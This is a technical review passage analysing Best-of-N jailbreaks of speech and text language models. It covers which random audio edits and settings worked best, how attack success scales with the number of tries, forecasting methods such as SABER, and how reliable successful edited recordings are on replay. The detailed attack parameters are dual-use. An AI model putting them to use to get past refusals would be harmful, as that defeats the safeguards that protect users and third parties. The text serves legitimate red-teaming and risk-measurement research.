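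A later test by Feng and colleagues on ten open speech models also suggests that the edits matter. One try with the unedited recording succeeded on 7.1% of requests on average, and 20 tries, 19 of them edited, succeeded on 22.3%. They did not run 20 unedited tries for comparison, but their models chose words without randomness, so repeating the unedited recording would have added almost nothing. Most of the increase must therefore come from the edits, apart from any extra answers that the grader wrongly counted as successes.

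### Keeping the edit constant

Edited recordings differ from the original and from one another, and the baseline can't show which difference matters. Hughes and colleagues partly addressed this by running the attack on Gemini Flash for 480 tries with the same edit every time. The success rate still rose with N, but much more slowly than with new edits. They attribute the slow pace to the lack of variety, and the remaining rise to the model's own randomness, since some recordings need many tries before they work.

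For the constant edit, the researchers set the standard deviation of the bell curve to 0, so every draw was 0. A draw of 0 still adds the three background sounds, so the model received the same slightly noisy recording 480 times, not the plain one.

They also tried three other standard deviations. The table converts each into the range that covers the middle two thirds of draws.

| Standard deviation | Speed | Pitch | Volume | Each background sound |
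|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | normal | unchanged | unchanged | 10 dB |
| 0.1 | 0.90 to 1.11 times | 2 semitones down to 2 up | 0.5 to 2 times | 8 to 12 dB |
| 0.25 | 0.77 to 1.30 times | 5 down to 5 up | 0.18 to 5.6 times | 5 to 15 dB |
| 0.5 | 0.59 to 1.68 times | 10 down to 10 up | 0.03 to 32 times | 0 to 20 dB |

The attack did best at 0.25. At 0.1, the copies are quite similar. At 0.5, about a third have their volume multiplied or divided by more than 32, enough to distort many recordings badly or leave them almost silent. Variety seems to help only while the model can still make out the request.

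Edits with six components also beat edits with four, although four already worked well. The paper doesn't identify the four, so the gain could come from extra variety or from one particularly useful component.

Hughes and colleagues ran all these comparisons on Gemini Flash to choose settings for the main experiment. They show the results as curves and don't give numbers for the size of the differences. The preference for 0.25 may not hold for GPT-4o, which probably filters sound differently.

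### Turning down the model's randomness

At temperature 0, the recording almost completely determines the model's answer, so the attack can succeed only if an edit makes a harmful answer the most likely one. Hughes and colleagues reran the attack at this setting with up to 10,000 tries per request for text, 7,200 for images and 1,200 for audio.

The attack still worked on every model, though less well than at temperature 1. For text, the drop in success rate ranged from 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 on Gemini Pro. The image results followed a similar pattern, and the drop was larger for audio.

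Hughes and colleagues guess that speech models filter their input heavily. If a filter removes most of the background music, two copies that differ mainly in their music will be nearly identical when they reach the language model. The edits then provide less variety, and the attack relies more on the model's random choice of words.

This fits GPT-4o, which appeared to use voice activity detection and often misidentified background sounds. It fits Gemini less well, because in the same researchers' listening tests Gemini correctly reported background music at every loudness they tried, so that sound was evidently reaching the model.

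There are at least two other possible explanations. The audio runs were much shorter than the text and image runs, so the edits had fewer chances to make a harmful answer the most likely one. Audio edits may also tend to make a harmful answer more likely without making it the most likely one, which would fit the finding that recordings that worked once usually fail when replayed. The published tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

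Rounding differences can change a model's output even at temperature 0. Hughes and colleagues also checked how much this helps an attacker by resending unedited text requests 500 times at that setting. The success rate stayed flat on every model except Gemini Pro, so rounding seems to contribute little. They did not run this check with audio.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with text in *Depth, Not Breadth*. In one arm of their experiment, they sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0. The answers looked like 100 separate attempts because they differed slightly with how the server grouped its work, but Zhang and colleagues concluded that they were one attempt repeated. They raised the temperature to 1 and ran everything again. They recommend routinely counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by N. A low figure may mean that the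 attempts weren't separate, but it can also occur when a filter returns the same refusal every time.

In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, an independent text study from November 2024, Vega, Huang and colleagues made 25 randomly edited versions of each of 450 harmful requests, for example by changing or deleting a few characters. When the models always chose the most probable token, and so added no randomness of their own, the edits raised the success rate by up to 11 to 21 percentage points on the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models. When the models chose words at random, so that the unedited request also got 25 different answers, the edits added a further gain only some of the time. With so few tries, the model's own randomness can sometimes work as well as the edits.

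### One change at a time

Hughes and colleagues looked for a single audio edit that would work without thousands of random combinations. Using a synthetic American female voice, they varied the speed from a quarter of normal to four times normal, the pitch by up to ten semitones either way, and the volume from a hundredth to a hundred times the original. They also tried background speech, noise and music at many levels, echoes from rooms of different sizes, and voices with other accents and emotional tones.

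No single change raised the success rate by more than about 5 percentage points on any model. The GPT-4o results cover only 74 requests, so 5 points there amounts to fewer than four requests. Some of this gain may also be luck, since the researchers tried many settings and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is.

A few patterns did appear:

- Success fell almost to zero above three times normal speed, probably because the models could no longer follow the words.
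- Slower speech gave Gemini Pro one of its largest gains, while Gemini Flash and DiVA did best between normal and double speed.
- Noise and music worked best when they were quieter than the voice.
- A second speaker rarely helped, and echo made little difference.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that developers' training already covers ordinary changes in sound, and that combining several changes gets past it. The sweeps can't establish this because they set a harder test than Best-of-N does, as do the searches for one edit that works on many requests. Complete edits also look weak when judged the way a sweep is. The researchers tried 480 of them on every request, and none succeeded on more than 4% of the requests on either Gemini model.

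Most of the gap between a gain of 5 points and a success rate of 59% therefore comes from the number of different tries. To measure how much combining the components adds, someone would have to run the full loop while varying only one component, such as speed. The nearest published test compares four components with six.

### Why variety could help

Hughes and colleagues propose that edits work by greatly increasing the entropy of the model's output; that is, they spread its possible answers over a wider range. Simple probability shows when this would help an attacker.

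For one request, let p₀ be the per-try success probability of the unedited recording, and let p̄ be the average per-try success probability over all the edits the program might draw. The chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p₀)^N if the attacker resends the original

1 − (1 − p̄)^N if the attacker draws a new edit each time

Edits beat resending only if they raise the average chance of success, because the second formula depends only on that average. Edits that made some copies more likely to succeed and others less likely, but left the average at p₀, would gain the attacker nothing on that request.

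Rare lucky edits can do that. Suppose the original succeeds once in 10,000 tries, one edit in 100 raises the chance to 10%, and the other 99 never work. The average chance over edits is then 1 in 1,000, ten times the chance for the original.

| What the attacker sends 500 times | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| The original recording | 4.9% |
| One randomly edited copy | about 1% |
| A new edited copy each time | 39% |

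The last two rows have the same average chance per try. Sending one copy repeatedly does badly because that copy is probably one of the 99 that never work, while new edits give the attacker many chances to find one that does. The difference is smaller when no single copy is very likely to succeed. For text models, *Escaping Alignment* finds that repeated answers to one edit work as well as new edits, up to a point.

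Edits can raise the average without favouring harmful answers overall. A probability close to zero has almost no room to fall but plenty of room to rise. Suppose each edit shifts the natural logarithm of the odds of a harmful answer by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation s. Half the edits then lower the odds, yet the average odds grow by a factor of

e^(s²/2)

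This is about 1.6 when s is 1 and 7.4 when s is 2. Random variation alone could therefore produce an advantage as large as the one measured on Gemini Pro.

Entropy is an imprecise name for this effect, because a model's output can vary widely even when every answer is a refusal. More randomness did not always help in the experiments. On Gemini Flash, a temperature of 1.2 did worse than 1, just as the widest spread of edits did worse than the medium one. Hughes and colleagues did not measure the entropy of the answers, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

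A competing explanation is that noisy or distorted speech weakens refusals, so most edits help a little and variety matters less. The single-change sweeps are evidence against this, since no one kind of distortion helped much, but several together might help more.

The constant-edit test seems to favour variety, but the edit it repeated was unusually mild. It left the voice unchanged, while a typical edit also changes the speed, pitch and volume. The slow rise may be due as much to the weak edit as to the repetition. A better test would draw one edit of ordinary strength for each request, send the edited copy 480 times, and compare the result with 480 new edits. Hughes and colleagues resent edited copies many times, but only copies that had already succeeded, which probably work better than average.

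## Why does success follow a power law in the number of samples?

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose with N regularly enough to describe with a power law, in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

The power law is −ln(S) = aN^(−b), where S is the success rate as a fraction between 0 and 1, N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants. The left-hand side is 0 when every request succeeds, 0.69 when half do and 2.3 when a tenth do, so it measures how far the attack is from complete success. At high success rates, it nearly equals the fraction of requests for which no try has succeeded yet. At 90% success, for example, it is 0.105, and that fraction is 0.1.

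The constant a is the distance at N = 1, and b sets how quickly the distance shrinks as N grows. Every tenfold increase in N multiplies the distance by 10^(−b), so the relation is a straight line on log-log axes.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of requests at N = 100 and on 50% at N = 1,000. The negative natural logs of these rates are 1.204 and 0.693. The second is 0.576 times the first, which makes the power-law exponent b about 0.24. At N = 10,000 the negative log should shrink by the same factor again, to 0.399, giving a success rate of e^(−0.399), or about 67%. The next two tenfold increases in N would raise the rate to 79% and 88%.

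To fit the line, Hughes and colleagues averaged 100 simulated runs, took logarithms and used ordinary linear regression. They chose values of N evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale so that the thousands of late tries would not outweigh the early ones, and they left out the first five points. The line fitted well for many models and for all three kinds of input. For some models, including GPT-4o, the measured curve bent slightly below the line, so success rose a little faster than a power law predicts.

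They described the slope b as similar for many models, with most of the variation in a. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with six of the same authors, gives fitted values for the text attacks. The slopes vary more than that description suggests, from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o Mini. Ten times as many tries would cut the distance by 45% on the first model and 68% on the second. Its table has no values for audio.

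### Why a power law is surprising

For a single request, the attack should close the gap much faster. If p is the request's average chance of success over all possible edits, the chance of at least one success in N tries is, as before,

1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that every try fails, (1 − p)^N, shrinks exponentially as N grows. If each try has a 1 in 100 chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 37% after 100 tries, 13% after 200 and 0.004% after 1,000. Going from 100 tries to 1,000 divides the chance of failure by more than 8,000. In the invented case above, the same increase in N reduces the distance by less than half.

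Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out this mismatch. They had seen the same power law in earlier math experiments, in which other researchers gave the Pythia language models 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems. With more attempts, the chance of solving each problem approached certainty exponentially, while the average over all the problems followed a power law.

The mathematics data are a better test of the formula for a single request than the jailbreak data. A jailbreak run stops at its first success, so it gives only a rough estimate of p, about 1 divided by the number of tries. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect this difference explains why two ways of estimating b agreed less closely on the jailbreak data.

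### How averaging produces the power law

Success follows a power law because requests differ greatly in difficulty. Early tries break the easy requests, and the ones that remain have smaller and smaller chances of being broken. The table shows an invented collection in which each group of requests is ten times harder than the one before and half as large. The last three columns give the unbroken requests in each group as a percentage of the whole collection.

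| Chance per try | Share of requests | Unbroken after 100 tries | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.5% | 11.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.25% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Harder still | 6.25% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| All requests | 100% | 32.9% | 16.5% | 8.2% |

In each group, the number of requests that still fail falls exponentially once N passes the typical number of tries that group needs. But the total across all groups only halves with each tenfold increase in N, which is a power law with b = log₁₀2, or about 0.30. The power law comes from the sizes of the groups, even though no single request follows it.

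The same argument works for a continuous spread of difficulty. Let f(p) be the density of requests at each value of p, so that f is large where many requests have similar chances. The share still unbroken after N tries is

U(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

When N is large, only requests with p close to zero contribute, and for them (1 − p)^N is very nearly e^(−Np). Suppose that the density near zero has the form C × p^(b−1), where C is a constant. Substituting u = Np gives

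U(N) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp = C × N^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

The last integral, taken from zero to infinity, is the gamma function Γ(b), which does not depend on N. When few requests remain, −log(success rate) is nearly equal to U(N), so it follows the same power law.

For example, if p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the unbroken share after N tries is exactly 1/(N + 1), which is a tenth after 9 tries and a hundredth after 99. This is a power law with b = 1.

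Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), then −log(success rate) approaches a power law with exponent b as N grows. They also proved that, under mild technical conditions, a power law with exponent b at large N requires a density of that form.

The share of requests whose chance p of success on a single sample is below some small value x must be proportional to x^b. With b = 0.3, about half as many requests have a chance below 1 in 10,000 as below 1 in 1,000. When b is less than 1, as in all the published text fits, the density of requests keeps rising as p approaches zero. A smaller b means a larger share of very hard requests and slower progress for the attacker.

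Other distributions of p don't produce a power law. If every request has the same p, the average success rate approaches 100% exponentially, just as it does for each request. If p varies but never falls below some minimum above zero, the average eventually does the same, because even the hardest requests have at least that chance of success on each sample.

### The Llama 3 exception

Schaeffer and colleagues use that last case to explain why one model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law under the text attack. They report that every request succeeded within the permitted number of tries. There was therefore no concentration of requests near p = 0, and the gap to complete success shrank faster than any power law.

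Schaeffer and colleagues' account conflicts with the original one. Hughes and colleagues reported a final success rate of 94% for their undefended Llama model and attributed the plateau at the end of its curve to reclassifying false alarms. Schaeffer and colleagues may have used the grader's verdicts from before the hand check, although neither paper settles this. If so, the theorem would still explain the shape of the recorded curve, but some requests counted as broken may never have received a harmful answer.

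### Are some requests reliably harder?

The explanation requires some requests to remain much more likely to succeed than others on each try. If every request had the same chance of success per try, and 59% had succeeded by try 7,200, as on Gemini 1.5 Pro, only about 1% would have succeeded by try 100 and 12% by try 1,000. Hughes and colleagues observed successes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which implies many more early successes than equal chances would produce.

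They also measured difficulty directly in audio by trying the same 480 edits on every request. A request's difficulty was 1 − p, where p was the share of edits that got a harmful answer. They did this on both Gemini 1.5 models, with human recordings and five synthetic voices. The table shows how closely difficulty on Gemini Flash matched difficulty on Gemini Pro.

| Voice | Correlation between the two models |
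|---|---|
| Laughing | 1.00 |
| Nervous | 0.92 |
| Standard American | 0.73 |
| Chinese accent | 0.66 |
| Portuguese accent | 0.65 |
| Human recordings | 0.58 |

For human recordings, the kind used in the main attack, difficulty on one model was moderately correlated with difficulty on the other (0.58, where 0 would mean no correlation). Difficulty was also correlated between voices. On Gemini Pro, every pair of voices had a correlation above 0.5. On Gemini Flash, the weakest correlations were between the human recordings and the laughing and nervous voices.

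These correlations may depend heavily on a few easy requests. A request that works once in 5,000 tries will usually fail on all 480 edits, just like one that never works. Many of the hardest requests probably had a measured difficulty of exactly 1 on both models, so the experiment could not rank them. A correlation of 1.00 between two different models is suspiciously high, and could arise if only a handful of requests ever succeeded in that voice.

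The text experiments cover more of the range because each run made up to 10,000 tries. When requests were ranked by the number of tries they needed, the rankings for most models correlated with each other at 0.6 to 0.8. For a Llama 3 model with a defence called circuit breaking, the correlations with other models were only 0.3 to 0.5, so that defence seems to change which requests are hard. Rankings also matched moderately well between text, images and audio.

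The ranking of requests by difficulty was more consistent across models than the number of tries each request took, which often differed by several orders of magnitude. A request that is hard on one model is therefore likely to be hard on another, but the number of tries it takes on one poorly predicts the number it takes on the other.

None of this explains why difficulty has the particular distribution that gives a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures. One is that people who build test collections aim for a wide spread of difficulty. The other is that researchers are more likely to notice and publish a neat pattern than a messy one. If the first conjecture is right, b depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model, so the same voice model could have a different slope on a different collection.

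### Forecasting from the first 1,000 tries

A reliable power law would let a developer estimate the risk from an attacker who makes many tries without running the full attack. Hughes and colleagues tested this by fitting a power law to the first 1,000 tries and extrapolating. For audio, they forecast the success rate at N = 7,200 with an average error of 2.5 percentage points. The average error was 6.3 points for images at the same N and 4.4 points for text at N = 10,000.

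The forecast error for audio is small compared with the predicted change. If Gemini Pro's successes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, its success rate would have risen by about 13 percentage points between tries 1,000 and 7,200. But the test covered only about a sevenfold increase in N. It also used the same requests at both ends, so it doesn't measure how well a forecast would hold for new requests.

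Across the three kinds of input, the forecasts were accurate for models with low final success rates but consistently too low for models with high ones. Hughes and colleagues traced part of this error to their simulated runs, which treat any request that hasn't succeeded after 1,000 tries as having no chance of success. This makes the curve too flat as it nears try 1,000, so extending it gives a forecast that is too low.

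Their correction gave each unbroken request a small chance instead:

1. For a request that had succeeded, they set p to 1 divided by the number of tries it took.
2. They took the smallest of these values as the upper limit for every unbroken request.
3. They drew a chance for each unbroken request at random, on a logarithmic scale, between that limit and a value about 32 times smaller.
4. They simulated new runs from these chances and fitted the power law again.

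If the hardest request to break took 1,000 tries, for example, a request that never broke would be assigned a chance of success per try between 1 in 1,000 and about 1 in 32,000. The factor of 32 was chosen by matching short and long runs of a separate text attack on GPT-4o Mini.

The correction reduced the forecast error on text from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did badly on models that resisted the image attack, where the forecast was 32 points too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 points too high for Gemini Pro. The assumed chances were evidently much too large for these models, and tuning the factor on an easily broken model could not have shown this.

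### Estimating the hard requests from fewer tries

Later methods estimate the distribution of p and calculate the curve from it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on artificial data with a known exponent b. Their estimate of b had about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit, or equivalently needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. The method works because the number of requests with no successes shows how many have a chance of success too small for the test to measure, even though their individual values remain unknown.

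Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Feng, Liang and colleagues who attacked open speech models, applied the idea to jailbreaks of text models in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Their method, SABER, assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero, its density is proportional to p^(α−1), so α takes the place of b.

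SABER makes the same number of tries at every request, typically 100, and counts all the successes instead of stopping at the first. It finds the values of α and β that make those counts most likely, then extends the measured success rate from n tries to a larger number N:

success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the unbroken share falls from 40% to 16% at N = 1,000, for a success rate of 84%. A larger α means faster growth. (One sentence in the paper has this relationship backwards, but the formula is clear.)

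Feng, Liu and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models and two automated graders. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the success rate at N = 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The comparison method, which used each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, had an average error of 12.04 points. It did worse because it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed.

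The average error makes SABER look somewhat more accurate for Best-of-N than it is, because it includes attacks whose success rates were already close to 100% and easy to predict. On the four tests that used the random text edits from the original attack, SABER's average error was 2.8 points, compared with 19.0 for the simpler method. Its largest error in those tests was against GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6%.

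A test with one try per request can mislead, because an attack whose success rate rises faster with more tries eventually overtakes one that starts higher. In the experiments on GPT-4.1-mini, random text edits were less successful at first than a trained attack model called ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by N = 15.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends a beta distribution and criticises straight-line fits on log-log axes as statistically flawed. The paper got more accurate forecasts from a limited sampling budget by concentrating tries on the difficult tasks instead of dividing them equally. A few dozen tries are enough to establish that a request is easy, while the success rate at large N depends on the requests that have almost never succeeded.

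### Faster growth at large N

Two groups argued in 2026 that the power law does not describe the whole curve. Both tested text models rather than audio, as did Feng, Liu and colleagues.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied repeated answers to harmful prompts, with and without an added string of text designed to weaken refusals. Without the string, the unbroken share fell slowly, as a power law. With a strong one, it eventually fell exponentially. They combine the two cases in one formula:

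unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The exponent ν plays the same role as b, and μ depends on the hardest prompts. If some prompts have chances of success arbitrarily close to zero, μ is 0 and only the power law remains. If even the hardest prompt has a chance above zero, μ is approximately equal to that chance. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the exponential factor is 0.90 at N = 100, 0.37 at N = 1,000 and 0.00005 at N = 10,000, so the curve shifts from roughly a power law to exponential decay at around 1,000 tries.

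Halder and colleagues found that the curve for the small model Llama 3.2 3B bent markedly under attack, while the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a straight line. Their theoretical explanation borrows from the physics of spin glasses, materials whose atoms can settle into many stable arrangements. In it, possible answers fall into clusters, some of them harmful, and the text added by the attack makes the harmful clusters more likely. Weak added text leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, but strong text gives every prompt at least some chance of a harmful answer.

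In the closest audio comparison, Hughes and colleagues put a spoken jailbreak prefix before each request and then edited the whole recording. At N = 6,000, adding the prefix raised the success rate from 59% to 87% on Gemini Pro and from 70% to 94% on Gemini Flash. The combined attack needed 31 tries on Pro and 24 on Flash to match what edits alone had achieved in 6,000. The prefix made many hard requests easier, but the researchers did not test whether it also changed the curve from a power law to an exponential.

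*Escaping Alignment* has a simpler explanation for the exponential bend. Any test uses a finite list of requests, and one of them is the hardest. Once the others have almost certainly succeeded, the gap between the average success rate and 100% depends on that request alone, and the gap for a single request always shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. On this explanation, the bend comes from the length of the list, and when the researcher took random subsets of the requests, larger subsets did bend later.

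The two explanations overlap, since both depend on the smallest p. An added string that makes the hardest request easier would also move the bend caused by a finite list to a smaller N, where an experiment can detect it. Repeating the attack with many more requests would help separate the explanations, because a bend caused by the list would move to larger N, while one caused by a true minimum chance would not move.

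### Separating new edits from repeated answers

*Escaping Alignment* also proposes a different curve. Its model treats a refusal as a barrier that an answer must cross. For one request and one edit, the chance of a harmful answer is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

with an upper limit of 1. Here α is a fixed barrier for the request, unrelated to SABER's α, and T is the temperature. The second barrier, η, takes a new random value with each edit. Sending a new edit draws a new η, while asking again with the same edit only gives the attacker another attempt at the same barrier.

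For N edits with M answers to each, the success rate is

1 − average over requests of [average over edits of (1 − p)^M]^N

While M is small, only the total number of answers, N × M, matters, so ten answers to one edit are worth about as much as one answer to each of ten edits. Repeated answers begin to lose value when M reaches roughly e^α for a typical request. Based on the fitted values, this is between 2 and 15 answers for the four safety-trained models in the study. An attacker who finds it easy to collect several answers to one edit could therefore do so without losing much of their value, at least on these models.

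Five fitted numbers describe the average height and spread of the barriers for each language model. Because the combined barriers follow roughly a bell curve across requests, very hard requests are rarer than they would be under a power law. The slope on log-log axes should therefore keep steepening as N grows. In one set of measurements, it rose from about 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 at an N of a few hundred. The downward bend in the 2024 GPT-4o curve is consistent with this but far too slight to confirm it.

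The researcher fitted three curves to the first 100 edits and compared their forecasts with results up to N = 10,000, using two Qwen models and three ways of grading. The barrier model's forecast of the unbroken share was off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.2, compared with 1.3 to 2 for SABER's beta distribution and 1.4 to 20 for a power law.

The differences in success rate are smaller than these factors suggest. On the smaller Qwen model with the main grader, the barrier model and the beta distribution diverged only once the share of unbroken requests fell below 0.1%, or less than half a request on a list of 400. People who checked that grader's verdicts on the same model judged only 14% of the flagged answers harmful, so most of the measured successes were false alarms. The barrier model also did best with stricter grading, which is better evidence in its favour.

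Most of the experiments added random noise to the vectors that represent a written prompt inside the language model. Audio edits also change the vectors that reach a language model, so the same explanation of the power law might apply to speech, but nobody has published a test of this.

The original audio data are probably not enough to distinguish between these curves. Suppose Gemini Pro's success rate rose by about 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase in N, reaching 59% at N = 7,200. That is not a power law, but its slope on the axes used for the fit would be 0.20 between N = 10 and 100, 0.18 between 100 and 1,000, and 0.20 between 1,000 and 7,200. These slopes are so similar that almost anyone would draw a straight line through the curve. The power law summarizes the measured range well, but it is much less certain to hold beyond it.

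### Would every request succeed eventually?

Hughes and colleagues suggest that, if the trend continues, the attack may eventually succeed on any request, though they call for tests at much larger N. The fit alone cannot support this, because a × N^(−b) always shrinks to zero as N grows, so the formula approaches 100% success whatever data it is fitted to. Their corrected forecast also assumes that the attack can succeed on every request.

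Requests that can never succeed (p = 0) would cap the success rate. If they made up a fifth of all requests, it would level off at 80%. The table compares the power law from the invented case at the start of this section with a curve that passes through the same two points but levels off at 80%.

| N | Power law with no ceiling | Power law with an 80% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
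| 10,000 | 67% | 64% |
| 100,000 | 79% | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 88% | 76% |

At N = 10,000 the curves are only three points apart, about the size of an ordinary forecasting error, so a researcher would need far more tries to tell them apart. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares several kinds of text attack and describes success with a saturating exponential, so a curve that levels off can also be a reasonable summary of jailbreak data.

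Results for single requests don't settle the matter either. On Gemini Pro, 65 requests remained unbroken after 7,200 tries. For any one of them, this is strong evidence only that its chance of success per try, p, is below about 1 in 2,400. The result fits 1 in 100,000, 1 in a billion or zero about equally well.

In principle, a model that samples at temperature 1 gives every possible answer some probability, because the formula for choosing tokens never produces an exact zero. Every request would therefore succeed after enough tries, unless the service discards unlikely tokens before sampling or uses a filter that always catches certain answers. Even without these measures, the chance may be too small to matter. If a request has a 1 in a million chance of succeeding on each try, an attacker would need about 3 million tries for a 95% chance of success, or roughly 4,200 hours of five-second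 recordings.

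## Does an edit that worked once work again?

Usually it doesn't. Hughes and colleagues took each edited recording that had got a harmful answer from Gemini 1.5 Flash and sent the identical file 200 more times at temperature 1. On average, 15% of the new answers were harmful. The median was about 2%, so half of the recordings worked on roughly four or fewer of the 200 replays. (The paper's main text gives the number of replays as 100, but the audio appendix gives 200.)

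This percentage is a recording's reliability. The mean is far above the median because a few recordings worked often and most almost never did. Since the mean is 15%, at most 30% of the recordings can have a reliability of 50% or more.

Inconsistent grading cannot explain most of the failed replays. In *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks for audio models, GPT-4o graded 1,080 answers three times each, and its grades differed on only 0.83% of them. Grading errors matter more for the median. A recording with 2% reliability has only four harmful answers in 200, so one or two mistakes would noticeably change its figure. Hughes and colleagues don't describe checking the replays by hand, which would have meant reading more than 20,000 answers.

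### Audio compared with text and images

Hughes and colleagues also replayed successful text and image inputs and report average reliabilities of 30% for text and 25% for images. The audio figure is lower, but it comes from Gemini Flash alone, while the text and image figures are averages over six models.

| Model | Text, temperature 1 | Text, temperature 0 | Images, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
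| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |

On Gemini Flash, text reliability was 15.5%, almost the same as audio reliability. Most of the gap between the text and audio averages comes from the two Claude models, which don't accept audio. Nobody has published replay figures for GPT-4o's voice service, so its reliability could be quite different.

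At temperature 0, a successful text prompt tended either to work on nearly every replay or to fail on nearly every one, as expected when the model always picks its most likely words. Many prompts that had succeeded at temperature 1 failed consistently at 0, so the model's most likely answer to them was a refusal. Hughes and colleagues replayed the audio only at temperature 1, but the low median success rate suggests that refusal was also the most likely answer to many of the audio prompts.

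### Why most successes are lucky

The replay test covers only recordings that had already succeeded, and this selection affects what reliability measures. For any one request, the per-try success probability p varies from edit to edit. An edit with p = 50% is 25 times as likely to succeed when the program draws it as an edit with p = 2%, so strong edits are overrepresented among the successes. Each edit counts in proportion to its own p, which gives

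expected reliability = E[p × p] / E[p] = E[p²] / E[p]

where E means the average over all the edits the program might draw. The same quantity can be written as

expected reliability = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

where Var(p) is the variance of p. If every edit had the same p, the variance would be zero and a replay would work exactly as often as a new edit. The more the edits differ, the further reliability rises above the average chance. Stopping at the first success doesn't alter the formula, because the program draws every edit independently of the ones before.

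An invented mix of two kinds of edit reproduces both of the measured figures:

| Kind of edit | Share of all edits | p | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.5% | 50% | 28% |
| Weak | 98.5% | 2% | 72% |

The average chance is

E[p] = 0.015 × 0.5 + 0.985 × 0.02 = 0.0272

and the average of the squares is

E[p²] = 0.015 × 0.25 + 0.985 × 0.0004 = 0.0041

The expected reliability is 0.0041 / 0.0272, or about 15%. The median is 2%, because 72% of the successful recordings carry weak edits.

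On this account, nearly three quarters of the successes come from edits that almost always fail. Each worked once because the model happened to sample an unusual response, and the loop stopped at that success. The other successes come from a few strong edits, which raise the mean without affecting the median.

A saved recording is still useful despite its low reliability. In this mix, replaying a recording that has succeeded once is more than five times as likely to work as trying a new random edit, which works 2.7% of the time.

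Other mixes would fit the same two numbers. The real figures also pool about 113 requests of differing difficulty, and a few requests that nearly any edit could break would raise the mean just as a few strong edits would. The next experiment helps distinguish these explanations.

### Small changes to a working recording

Hughes and colleagues made slight changes to the successful recordings for Gemini Flash and replayed them. They call the resulting loss of reliability brittleness.

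| Change | Average reliability |
|---|---|
| None: the identical file | 14.57% |
| The same edit, applied again to the original | 9.66% |
| "Please" and "thanks" added to the request | 2.45% |
| Speech 10% faster before the edit | about 1.5% |

The regenerated file sounds identical to the old one. But the software that changes the speed involves some randomness, so more than half of the loudness readings in the new file differ slightly. These differences reduced the reliability by about a third.

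The result for added words is harder to interpret because a speech synthesiser produced the polite words, while people had recorded the requests. Adding the words therefore also put a different voice at each end of the recording. The speed change doesn't have this problem, and it reduced reliability even more, by a factor of about ten.

With slightly faster speech, the average success rate of the reliable recordings fell to about 1.5%. If they had worked because their requests were easy, nearly any edit would still have worked. A recording's reliability therefore depends mostly on the exact combination of the edit and the underlying speech.

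A fall to 1.5% or 2.45% is about what we would expect from replacing each successful edit with a new random one, which would work 2.7% of the time in the hypothetical mix. Small changes lower reliability because the recordings were chosen for having worked. The same changes would probably improve a recording that had a below-average chance of working.

The drop from 14.57% to 9.66% is less certain than the larger drops. The test had only about 113 recordings, so a dozen of them falling from 50% to 2% would account for the whole difference.

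Hughes and colleagues conclude that methods which improve an edit step by step may struggle to beat random sampling, since even a small change to a successful recording tends to make it less likely to work. Such methods depend on similar recordings having similar chances of success. However, the test used arbitrary changes, whereas an optimiser would keep only those that helped. It would still need many replays to recognise them, because a single answer gives very little information about whether the chance of success has risen from 2% to 4%.

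Language models can also be sensitive to small edits in written requests. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) slightly reworded prompts for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without changing their meaning. The models complied only 4–5% of the time overall, but some rewordings turned refusals into compliance or the reverse.

### Using one edit on other requests

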